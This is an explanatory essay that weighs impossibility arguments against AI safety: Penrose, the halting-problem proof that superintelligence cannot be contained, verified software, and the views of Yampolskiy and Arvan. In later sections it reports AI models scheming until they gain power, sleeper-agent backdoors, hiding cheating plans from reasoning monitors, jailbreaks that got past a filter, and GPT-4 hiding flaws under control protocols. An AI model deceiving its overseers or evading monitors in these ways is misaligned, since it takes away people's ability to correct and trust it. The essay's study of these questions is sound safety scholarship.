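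These results don't refute step 1 of Penrose's argument, because Lean is itself a formal system, so a proof that passes its check can't be a proof of Lean's own G. But they count heavily against his prediction that the lack of understanding would show in mathematics. The philosopher Maudlin had pointed out in *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995) that everything a person ever says is finite, so some program could produce it. Penrose replied in 1996 that whoever wrote the correct mathematical answers into the program would need to understand them. OpenAI's staff could not have written in the answers, because nobody knew them.

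A defender of Penrose could say that the model borrowed its understanding from the mathematicians whose work it was trained on. The bizarre style of some manuscripts also fits the idea that it doesn't grasp what it is doing. But students learn from other people's work too, and some great mathematicians have been very hard to read. Whether the model understands in the inner sense remains open, but judged by its behaviour, it has solved problems that experts had failed to solve, at least where the Lean check matches the claim.

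### If Penrose is right

Even if Penrose is right about all four steps, we can conclude that computers are safe only if we also assume that a system needs inner understanding to do serious harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on ordinary chips, so if Penrose is right, they did it without understanding. A machine can also find a weakness in a bank's software without being able to prove its own G.

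Even if uncomputable understanding gives people a lasting advantage over machines, they can't rely on it to keep control, because nobody knows where the limit on machines lies or whether they would develop dangerous abilities before reaching it. Penrose expected the advantage to be visible in mathematics, but machines have now gone far beyond what he thought possible there.

Even if Penrose is right that computers can't understand, researchers can still study them. If a computer only computes, researchers can copy it, run it again from the same starting point, and change one number at a time to see what happens. On Penrose's theory, it is the human brain that no simulation can fully capture.

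Gödel's theorem does create a problem for one part of safety research. Suppose an AI system designs a successor that reasons by the same rules, then tries to prove that the successor's conclusions can be trusted. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the most direct proof is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI described this difficulty in 2013 and looked for ways around it.

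Penrose also told Times Higher Education that people might one day build a genuinely intelligent device by using the physics he is looking for, though not "via computing". If that device had goals of its own, its builders would have to make sure those goals were the right ones.

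## It is provably impossible: the computability proof of 2021

In 1936 Alan Turing proved a counterpart for programs of Gödel's theorem, which Penrose used against thinking machines. Turing showed that no procedure can answer certain questions correctly for every program. Some people conclude from this that nobody can make AI safe. If they are right, AI safety research is like trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, which mathematicians gave up after it was proved impossible in 1882.

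In the best-known version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that limits inherent in computing make total containment of a superintelligence impossible in principle. Their paper, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

The claim became stronger as it spread. The preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) called strict containment "infeasible", and the journal version called it "impossible". Two of the authors worked at a Max Planck institute, and the Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The Next Web followed with *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021). ScienceAlert summed up the scientists' verdict on whether people could control a superintelligence as "Almost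 definitely not", and Synced (2021) reported that Alfonseca also thinks nobody can fully control AGI.

The proof does not depend on how clever the machine is. ScienceAlert explained that people can't simulate a machine they can't comprehend, which may be true but is a different argument.

### The halting problem

A program halts if it finishes after a finite number of steps. A program that counts from 1 to 10 halts, and one that counts upwards forever does not. Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt:

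1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, H. Given any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, G. Given the text of a program, G runs H to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If the answer is "halts", G goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", G stops at once.
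3. Now give G its own text as input. If H answers that G halts, G runs forever. If H answers that G runs forever, G halts.
4. H is wrong either way, so nobody can write a perfect checker.

There is nothing strange about giving a program its own text. A program that counts words can count the words in its own code.

Running the program doesn't solve the problem. If it stops, you have your answer, but if it is still running after a year, it may stop tomorrow or run forever.

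### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about safety. They suppose that someone has a perfect harm checker, which always finishes and correctly says whether a given program will harm people. They then show that this person could also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P, and run it in isolation so that it can't harm anyone.
2. Build a new program that first runs P and then does something harmful, such as deleting a hospital's patient records.
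3. If P halts, the new program goes on to delete the records. If P runs forever, it never gets that far. The new program is therefore harmful exactly when P halts.
4. A perfect harm checker would therefore reveal whether P halts, for any P. Turing proved that impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

The program that defeats the checker can be simple enough for a student to write in a few minutes. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it ever finds one. Mathematicians know of none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they haven't proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether the program will ever open the safe.

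Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program and that its language includes an operation that harms people.

### Rice's theorem

The same method works for almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem, published by the mathematician Henry Rice in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

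Take the property of printing the letter X at some point. A program that runs forever in silence lacks this property, and some program Q has it. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P without showing its output and then behaves like Q. The new program prints X exactly when P halts, so a perfect checker for the letter X would solve the halting problem too. (If the silent program has the property in question, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

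Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, as if it covered any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Turing used in his proof. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) correctly limits the theorem to properties of a machine's behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the machine's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, which is easy to check. This distinction matters in practice because a rule about a program's text can guarantee something about its behaviour.

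Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. But the theorem also implies that no procedure can identify every program that plays good chess, yet people find out how well a chess program plays by having it play.

### What the theorem leaves open

The 2021 theorem is correct, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. The developers of an AI system need to check one program, and they can choose how to write it. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this objection and points out that people routinely predict some of the consequences of running a specific piece of code.

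For example, suppose a program controls a hospital pump that delivers a painkiller:

- Repeat the next three steps 24 times, once an hour.
- Read the dose that the nurse has requested.
- If it is more than 5 ml, reduce it to 5 ml.
- Deliver the dose.

The pump delivers at most 5 ml in each of 24 rounds, so the patient gets at most 120 ml whatever the nurse types. This proves that the program never exceeds a safe daily limit of 120 ml, and the halting problem doesn't prevent such a proof. The program also has to stop, because its only loop has a fixed limit. It is easy to check that every loop in a program has such a limit, because this only requires reading the program's text.

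An example from Alfonseca and colleagues now illustrates the same point. They described how hard it is to find "busy beavers", the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before they halt. About 40 five-state candidates then remained that nobody had proved to run forever. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled whether each of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines halts, and a computer checked the proof. The halting problem is still undecidable, because any method has to become more complicated without limit as the machines get larger. But people were still able to solve it for every five-state machine.

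A checker can also give a third answer, "unknown", and refuse permission whenever it does. This deals with an objection from Iyad Rahwan, one of the authors. He told the Max Planck Society that the halting problem makes a containment algorithm "unusable", because people wouldn't know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it. They could set a deadline, such as an hour, and not run the program if the checker hasn't proved it safe by then.

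Several systems in use work along these lines. The table is based on examples from Pérez-Acle.

| System | What it does | What people give up |
|---|---|---|
| Linux's eBPF verifier | Lets a program run in the core of the operating system only after proving it safe | Some safe programs |
| Proof-carrying code | Accepts only programs that come with a proof, which a computer checks | Safe programs that have no proof |
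| Ethereum's gas limit | Ends any transaction that uses more computation than its budget allows | Very long calculations |
| Runtime monitor | Lets the program run, but blocks a forbidden action when the program attempts it | A verdict in advance |

A cautious checker may refuse many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude rule on small model programs. It rejected every program whose text contained the forbidden operation, even if the program would never reach it. The rule never let a dangerous program through, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe programs with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Real checkers are much better, but they can't accept every safe program without also accepting some dangerous ones.

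Computer security has had such a result since the 1980s, when the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every computer virus without ever flagging a harmless program as one. Companies developed antivirus software anyway, and it catches most of the viruses that people encounter.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede much of this. They write that approximate methods could at best make the error rate arbitrarily small but never zero, and that people use smartphones every day without a proof that no app will start a nuclear war. They doubt that anyone can assume the same practical safety for a superintelligence, but they admit that computability theory can't settle this. So the theorem gives no reason to stop research, and they don't claim that it does.

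### Verified software

People have proved much more complicated programs correct than the one for the pump. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of the computer's memory. It is meant to run for as long as the computer is on, so its developers were not relying on it to halt.

In 2009 the Australian research group Trustworthy Systems completed a proof that the code of its seL4 kernel does exactly what its specification says. According to the group, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. People wrote the 200,000 lines of proof by hand, about 27 for each verified line of code, and a computer checked them. The whole project, including the kernel's design and a lot of new research, took about 25 person-years.

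seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years nobody has found a case in which the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, failed to do what its specification says. They have found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, which suggests that the proof made the difference. They have also proved that, in some configurations, the kernel prevents one application from changing another's data without permission. Such a proof could be useful to anyone who wants to keep an AI agent inside a test environment.

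But every proof has assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several, including that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct, and that the computer starts up properly. If a cosmic ray changes a number in memory, for example, the proof no longer applies. The proof that secrets don't leak also leaves out timing, so a program might still reveal a secret by how long it takes to respond. An AI system that escaped through one of these gaps would not contradict the proof.

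### The trouble with neural networks

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the appeal to verified software. They answer that verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, while a superintelligence would have to deal with the state of the whole world. This is a better argument than the theorem, and it rests on two serious difficulties.

One difficulty is that a proof needs an exact statement of what counts as harm. The developers of seL4 could say exactly which parts of memory a program may change, but nobody can yet define harm to a person that exactly. A computer performs the same kind of operation when it emails a train timetable as when it emails a blackmail threat. The 2021 proof avoids this difficulty by treating harm as a single labelled operation, and Pérez-Acle acknowledges that his forbidden operation is "not a model of harm"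 either.

The other difficulty is size. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of neural networks of 300 neurons each, designed to help drones avoid collisions. Other researchers have since verified much larger networks, but mostly for narrow properties, such as whether tiny changes to a picture can change the label a network gives it. The largest language models have at least hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers didn't choose those numbers one by one for reasons that could go into a proof, whereas seL4's developers designed their kernel with the proof in mind.

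Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is harmless, but the halting problem doesn't show that nobody ever will. AI systems that write computer-checked proofs, as OpenAI's mathematical model does, could also make verification take much less work.

Developers can already prove things about the ordinary software around a model. Suppose a company's AI agent can make payments only through a small program that refuses any payment above $100 without a manager's approval. The company can verify this program without understanding the model. The proof won't stop the agent from making a hundred payments of $99, or from deceiving the manager, so someone has to think of those possibilities too.

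### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They recommend building systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that the finished system always halts.

An ordinary neural network already halts, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each answer. In principle, someone could therefore check its answer to every possible input. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values. With only 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, a computer that tested a billion inputs per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

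Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each answer before anyone receives it and replaces any answer it rejects with one known to be acceptable. This doesn't require testing every possible input, and it works for any model that always halts.

An AI agent runs a model repeatedly in a loop, and the loop may never end even though each run of the model does. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They compare this to mortality in animals.

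But halting isn't enough. Suppose a program receives a number *n*, tests the first *n* even numbers greater than 2, and opens the safe if one of them is not the sum of two primes. It halts for every *n*, but nobody knows whether any *n* makes it open the safe. To guarantee that a complete check is possible even in principle, developers also have to limit the size of the input, as they do for neural networks.

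The most demanding assumption Melo and colleagues make is that someone has already written a judge, a program that correctly decides whether any answer is acceptable. Writing this program is a large part of the alignment problem. A judge that looks at one answer at a time might also approve every step of a harmful plan. Melo and colleagues are clear that guaranteeing a system halts doesn't make it aligned, and only makes it possible to check whether it is.

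### Programs written to defeat a checker

A limit on running time makes checking possible, but not necessarily fast. Pérez-Acle proved that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, do about as much work as running them up to the limit. The proof uses a variant of Turing's program G, which runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any answer the checker gives before time runs out is wrong. In the worst case, then, a perfect check in advance can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox.

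To find out how often such difficulties arise, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of different lengths. Only 1.6% were unsafe. A test of the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs in the group with the longest programs, but a test of 128 steps missed none in any group. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical".

That evidence from random programs is encouraging for ordinary software faults, but much less so for a capable AI system, which might deliberately write the rare programs that fool a test. The best defence is again to refuse to run any program the checker can't prove safe, which also blocks programs designed to be impossible to judge.

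Some rules are also easier to check than others. A checker can confirm that a program has broken the rule "never open the safe" by watching it happen, but it can't confirm obedience for every program that obeys. For the rule "eventually answer every request", Pérez-Acle proved that no procedure can confirm every case of obedience, and none can confirm every violation. He advises writing rules about something the program visibly does, such as recording its approval before it acts, because a finite record can show that the program has complied.

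### Systems that rewrite themselves

Two newer papers make broader claims of impossibility. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable and unpredictable behavior. But the paper is not an argument for giving up, since its full title offers a "contingent solution" to the alignment problem.

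Gumbau Mezquita answers Melo and colleagues. He agrees that people can, in principle, check one fixed, finite system, although this may take impossibly long. But he points out that no algorithm can do this for all finite systems, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. He thinks AGI would need a guarantee that covers all of them, because it could modify itself and nobody knows in advance what it would become.

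He then uses Rice's theorem again to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether the system's next modification will change its safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe.

The theorem requires a method of modification that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and Gumbau Mezquita defines AGI as capable of open-ended self-modification. Suppose the pump program rewrites its dosing schedule every night but can't change the 5 ml limit or the number of rounds. Its behaviour may change for years, but it will never deliver more than 120 ml in a day. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality. They may, but developers can choose to accept that, and he doesn't show that a system must be free to rewrite its own safeguards to be extremely useful.

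He also argues that having one AGI supervise another doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor good enough to audit an AGI would have to be an AGI itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a real problem for a supervisor that has to work out unaided whether a system is safe. But if the system has to supply a proof with each proposed change, a program far simpler than the system can check it. As seL4's developers observe, people are good at creating proofs and computers are very good at checking them, though people still have to decide what the proof must show.

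## AI cannot be controlled: Roman Yampolskiy and Marcus Arvan

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that nobody will ever control a superintelligence. Someone can hold this view and still agree that the halting problem settles nothing about any particular AI system. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, goes further and argues that nobody can reliably align even today's language models.

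In a podcast interview with The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy said it took him almost a decade of research to realise that he wasn't going to control "god-like super machines".

### Yampolskiy's case

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks how people can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to their own. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

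| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because the passenger could use the exercise |

With each row down the table, the car decides more for itself. Yampolskiy argues that people can give up some control to gain safety, but can't have full control and full safety at once. He also offers a paradox in which an AI system ordered to disobey can't obey the order without disobeying it.

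The paradox shows that nothing can obey every possible order, but restaurants work even though waiters can't do so either. The trade-off is a more serious problem, although many passengers would be happy with a car that stops on the shoulder.

In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, Yampolskiy argues that AI can't be controlled mainly because it can't be explained or predicted. He argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. This is plausible if full understanding means keeping track of every state, but control can require much less. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without tracking individual air molecules, because it only needs to measure temperature. For AI, nobody knows which few measurements would be enough.

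His example of unpredictability is a program that books flights. Its developers can list the likely mistakes, such as booking a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive, and test for each one. Developers of a system that discovers new physics can't make such a list, because they don't know what it will discover. This is a good reason to doubt that testing will catch everything, but it doesn't rule out limits that hold no matter what the system discovers, such as a laboratory's refusal to make certain chemicals for anyone.

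People also disagree about what they want. In *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview about the book, Yampolskiy gives the example of two religions that claim the same holy site. No AI system can satisfy both. He has proposed giving each person a private virtual universe, so that a system has to please only one person at a time.

Conflicts like this make it impossible to give everyone everything they want, with or without AI. They would matter a lot if one system made decisions for the whole world. But much safety research needs far less agreement, since hardly anyone wants an AI agent to lie to its owner or break into a water company's computers.

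### A machine that must never fail

Yampolskiy compares a controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He calls it a "perpetual safety machine", because it would have to avoid every disastrous mistake forever, however much it changed and whoever attacked it. In an interview with Thought Economics, he said that even one failure in a billion tries would be too many for something that could kill everyone. If AI systems made a billion decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving the first day.

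A tiny risk also adds up over the years. If the chance of disaster is *p* each year, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of disaster each year | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1% in the first year, then a tenth lower each year | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The last row is an exception to the rule that whatever can fail will eventually fail. The yearly risk never reaches zero, but it falls so fast that the total risk stays below 10% even if the system runs forever. Yampolskiy's conclusion therefore depends on whether people can keep reducing the yearly risk.

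Yampolskiy told Fridman that defenders can "keep up for a while", but that eventually the gap in intelligence will be too big. He also argues that an AGI can fail in infinitely many ways, so developers who fix one fault after another will always have infinitely many left. But an endless list of faults can have a small total risk. If the first fault has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and each of the others has half the chance of the one before, the total is at most 2%. Whether the actual risks shrink like this depends on the AI systems themselves.

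The comparison with perpetual motion makes the case that AI cannot be controlled look stronger than it is. Perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy, one of the best-tested laws in physics, and nobody has found a similar law about safety. Yampolskiy cites impossibility results from many fields, but each rules out something specific, as Rice's theorem rules out a universal program checker. His paper also quotes the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who observed that the conservation of energy at first seemed only an obstacle but proved very valuable to engineers. It led them to stop trying to build impossible engines and to build better ones within its limits.

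In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that control is possible. That is a fair demand to make of a company that wants to build a superintelligence, but it is too much to ask of researchers. They often look for a solution before anyone has proved that there is one, as they did with the malaria vaccine.

The paper also quotes a 2008 reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who argued that calling safe AI impossible in theory is a claim about every possible mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy does make such a claim, since he writes that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. But he told Info-Tech Research Group that he could be wrong, because one of his proofs might contain a mistake. He puts the chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity at over 99%, but has explained that this number just expresses his belief that control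 is impossible, so it is not separate evidence for that belief.

### Arvan's hidden goals

Arvan published his argument in the journal *AI & Society* in 2024. Arvan (2025) summarised it for a wider audience in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, where he calls alignment "a fool's errand".

Arvan first argues that a large language model has up to trillions of adjustable numbers and that people can give it a practically unlimited variety of prompts, so researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. He adds that they can't test the most important situation, a model with power over humanity, because no model has ever had it.

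Arvan then compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie to achieve its goals. Until that moment, both rules produce the same answers, so no test can show which one the model has learned.

That date has passed without a takeover, so we can reject the second rule. But we could write the same rule with a date in 2027, or any later year. However long a model behaves well, infinitely many hidden goals will be consistent with everything it has done.

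Philosophers know this problem from an example by Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Nobody expects emeralds dug up in 2050 to be blue, but no observation made before then can prove that they won't be.

If this made alignment hopeless, it would make trust in general hopeless too. A bridge that has stood for a century could still collapse next week, and a friend who has been loyal for years could still turn on you. People reasonably trust both anyway, because two explanations can fit the same evidence without being equally likely.

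Suppose that, before any tests, we consider only three things a model might have learned, and that it then gives 1,000 honest answers.

| What the model has learned | Probability before the test | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell the truth | 50% | 98% |
| Lie in a random 1% of answers | 49% | 0.004% |
| Tell the truth until it has power over people | 1% | 2% |

The test was useful because it practically ruled out a model that lies at random. But the honest model was 50 times as likely as the scheming one both before and after the test. Arvan is right that this kind of test can't tell those two apart, but he is wrong to treat that as proof that nobody can have good reason to trust a model, because those initial odds may rest on good reasons.

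A defender of Arvan can answer that we have such reasons for bridges and people but not for AI. Engineers know what holds steel together, and none of it depends on the date. Other people have brains and needs much like our own, and one person can rarely do much damage alone. Yampolskiy says in his 2026 interview that nobody has ever created a safe human, but that people are similar enough in power for a group to control any one of them.

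The best part of the case is the possibility that a model behaves well until it has power. This is less far-fetched than a model that turns bad on an arbitrary date, which is about as likely as a blue emerald. Unlike steel, a model can have a reason to hide how it would behave, because its developers would change its goals if they found that those goals conflicted with their own.

The more plausible version also gives researchers something to look for, because a model that waits for its chance has to recognise it, and this may leave traces in its internal activity. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described models that they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. A few months later, Anthropic found that a simple measurement of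 the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave.

Suppose such a measurement flags 90% of scheming models and 5% of honest ones. If it doesn't flag a model, the odds that the model is honest rise from 50:1 to 475:1 (50 × 0.95 against 1 × 0.1). But researchers can learn those percentages only from models whose hidden goals they already know, usually because they planted the goals themselves. A goal that arose by accident might look different inside the network.

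Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which parts of a network do what. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reports that experts increasingly disagree about its value. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) acknowledges that the methods are hard to apply to large models and that a network's concepts may not match human ones, but still argues that AI developers should make interpretability a main objective. Arvan thinks it can't succeed, because measurements inside a network are also finite in number and fit endlessly many rules. They do have this limitation, but so does every set of measurements in science.

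### What it would mean to solve the problem

People who disagree about whether anyone can solve alignment may mean different things by "solve". They may mean guaranteeing that no AI system will ever cause a catastrophe, reducing the risk to a level people would accept, as airline passengers do, or only making the known failures steadily rarer.

Yampolskiy is probably right that nobody will ever have a permanent guarantee of safety. Engineers don't have one for dams or aircraft either. He argues that AI is different because nobody gets a second chance after extinction, and writes that where existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yet he ends the same paper by saying that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts", and that this is much better than doing nothing. It is hard to believe both claims. A 1% risk of extinction is terrible, but anyone would prefer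 it to a 50% risk.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the idea of acceptable risk. When the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt asked him whether AI safety needs essentially perfect solutions, he replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, but some things are good enough and others are not. Hunt reports the exchange in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, published in Scientific American.

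Leike's standard requires an estimate of the risk, and Arvan's argument is strongest on this point. Airlines can estimate risk from their accident records, but weak AI systems may not fail in the same ways as powerful ones. Nobody can currently give a well-founded estimate for a superintelligence, and it would be reckless to build one on the assumption that the risk is acceptable.

Steady reduction is much easier to measure. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. The share of tests in which it secretly broke the rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%, though part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests. The same year, Anthropic tested a filter against 10,000 attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous information. The filter cut the share of attempts that succeeded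 from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then challenged the public to get past a version of the filter, and several people did so within a week.

In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. This is evidence against Arvan's claim that researchers can find such goals only after the model misbehaves, although the teams knew there was something to find.

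In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems acting as automated researchers reduced ten target failures. If this works for other failures, safety research could speed up along with AI. But automated researchers can only be scored on failures that someone has thought to measure, and Yampolskiy is mainly worried about the others.

Safety research has also had setbacks. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people or other programs check it for signs of cheating. In 2025 OpenAI found that a model penalised for writing down plans to cheat often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans. OpenAI has since reported that its newest model's reasoning became harder to monitor. Losing the ability to monitor reasoning would be serious, because it is one of the few ways to catch a model that behaves well for bad reasons.

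Yampolskiy predicted in 2020 that every future safety mechanism would eventually fail in some way. Anthropic's filter stopped most attacks, but some people got past it. That fits his prediction, but so would almost any outcome, since he set no deadline and didn't specify how bad the failure must be. These results show that researchers can reduce failures in existing models, often by a lot, but not that the same methods will work on a system far more intelligent than the people who test it.

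### Give up, or refuse to build it

Some people conclude from such arguments that safety research is pointless. Yampolskiy lists this among the objections in his 2021 survey, under the heading "AI Can't be Safe", and replies that "not trying is the first step towards failure". In his 2020 paper, he asks for more people and money for safety research. He points out that mathematicians didn't give up mathematics when Gödel proved that some truths are unprovable.

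Yampolskiy's main conclusion is that nobody should build a general superintelligence. In 2026 he called for a permanent ban, because he thinks the technology could kill everyone and a pause would not be enough. He would keep narrow systems, such as one that only predicts how proteins fold, and believes they could provide most of the economic benefits. He did tell Thought Economics that preparing for a superintelligence is "futile" if nobody can control it, but he meant this as a reason not to build one, not as a reason to dismiss the problem.

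Arvan, by contrast, thinks people can restrain AI systems only in the way they restrain one another, through police, armies and social pressure. This may work for systems no more powerful than we are. But Yampolskiy's point about equal power counts against it for a superintelligence, which the police might be unable to deter.

Arvan's proposal also leaves plenty of AI safety research to do, on policing models rather than aligning them. In 2023 Redwood Research tested ways to use a capable model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. GPT-4 wrote programs and sometimes tried to hide a flaw in them. A weaker model that the researchers trusted looked for suspicious programs, and people checked a small number of them.

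Hunt argues that if safety methods will always have gaps, working on them only encourages companies to build more powerful systems in the belief that someone will find a solution in time. Yampolskiy disagrees. He told Hunt that the research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought the figures were more likely to be one in a trillion and two in a trillion.

Hunt may be right even if Yampolskiy's figures are correct. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds a superintelligence, and that people then have a 1% chance of surviving it. Their overall chance of survival is 50.5%. If safety research doubles the 1% to 2% but also encourages companies enough to raise the chance of building one to 60%, the overall chance of survival falls to 41.2%.

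Suppose instead that the research is more effective and raises the chance of surviving a superintelligence from 50% to 80%. With the same effect on companies, the overall chance of survival rises from 75% to 88%. Whether safety research does more good than harm therefore depends on how well it works and how much it encourages companies. Hunt gives no evidence about the size of either effect. He proposes a worldwide pause in developing the most advanced models while people debate AI safety.

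A ban, like Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer, would need reliable tests, and many useful systems fall somewhere between narrow and general. It is easy to allow a program that only predicts how proteins fold, but harder to decide whether to allow one that also reads the scientific literature, plans experiments and orders the chemicals.
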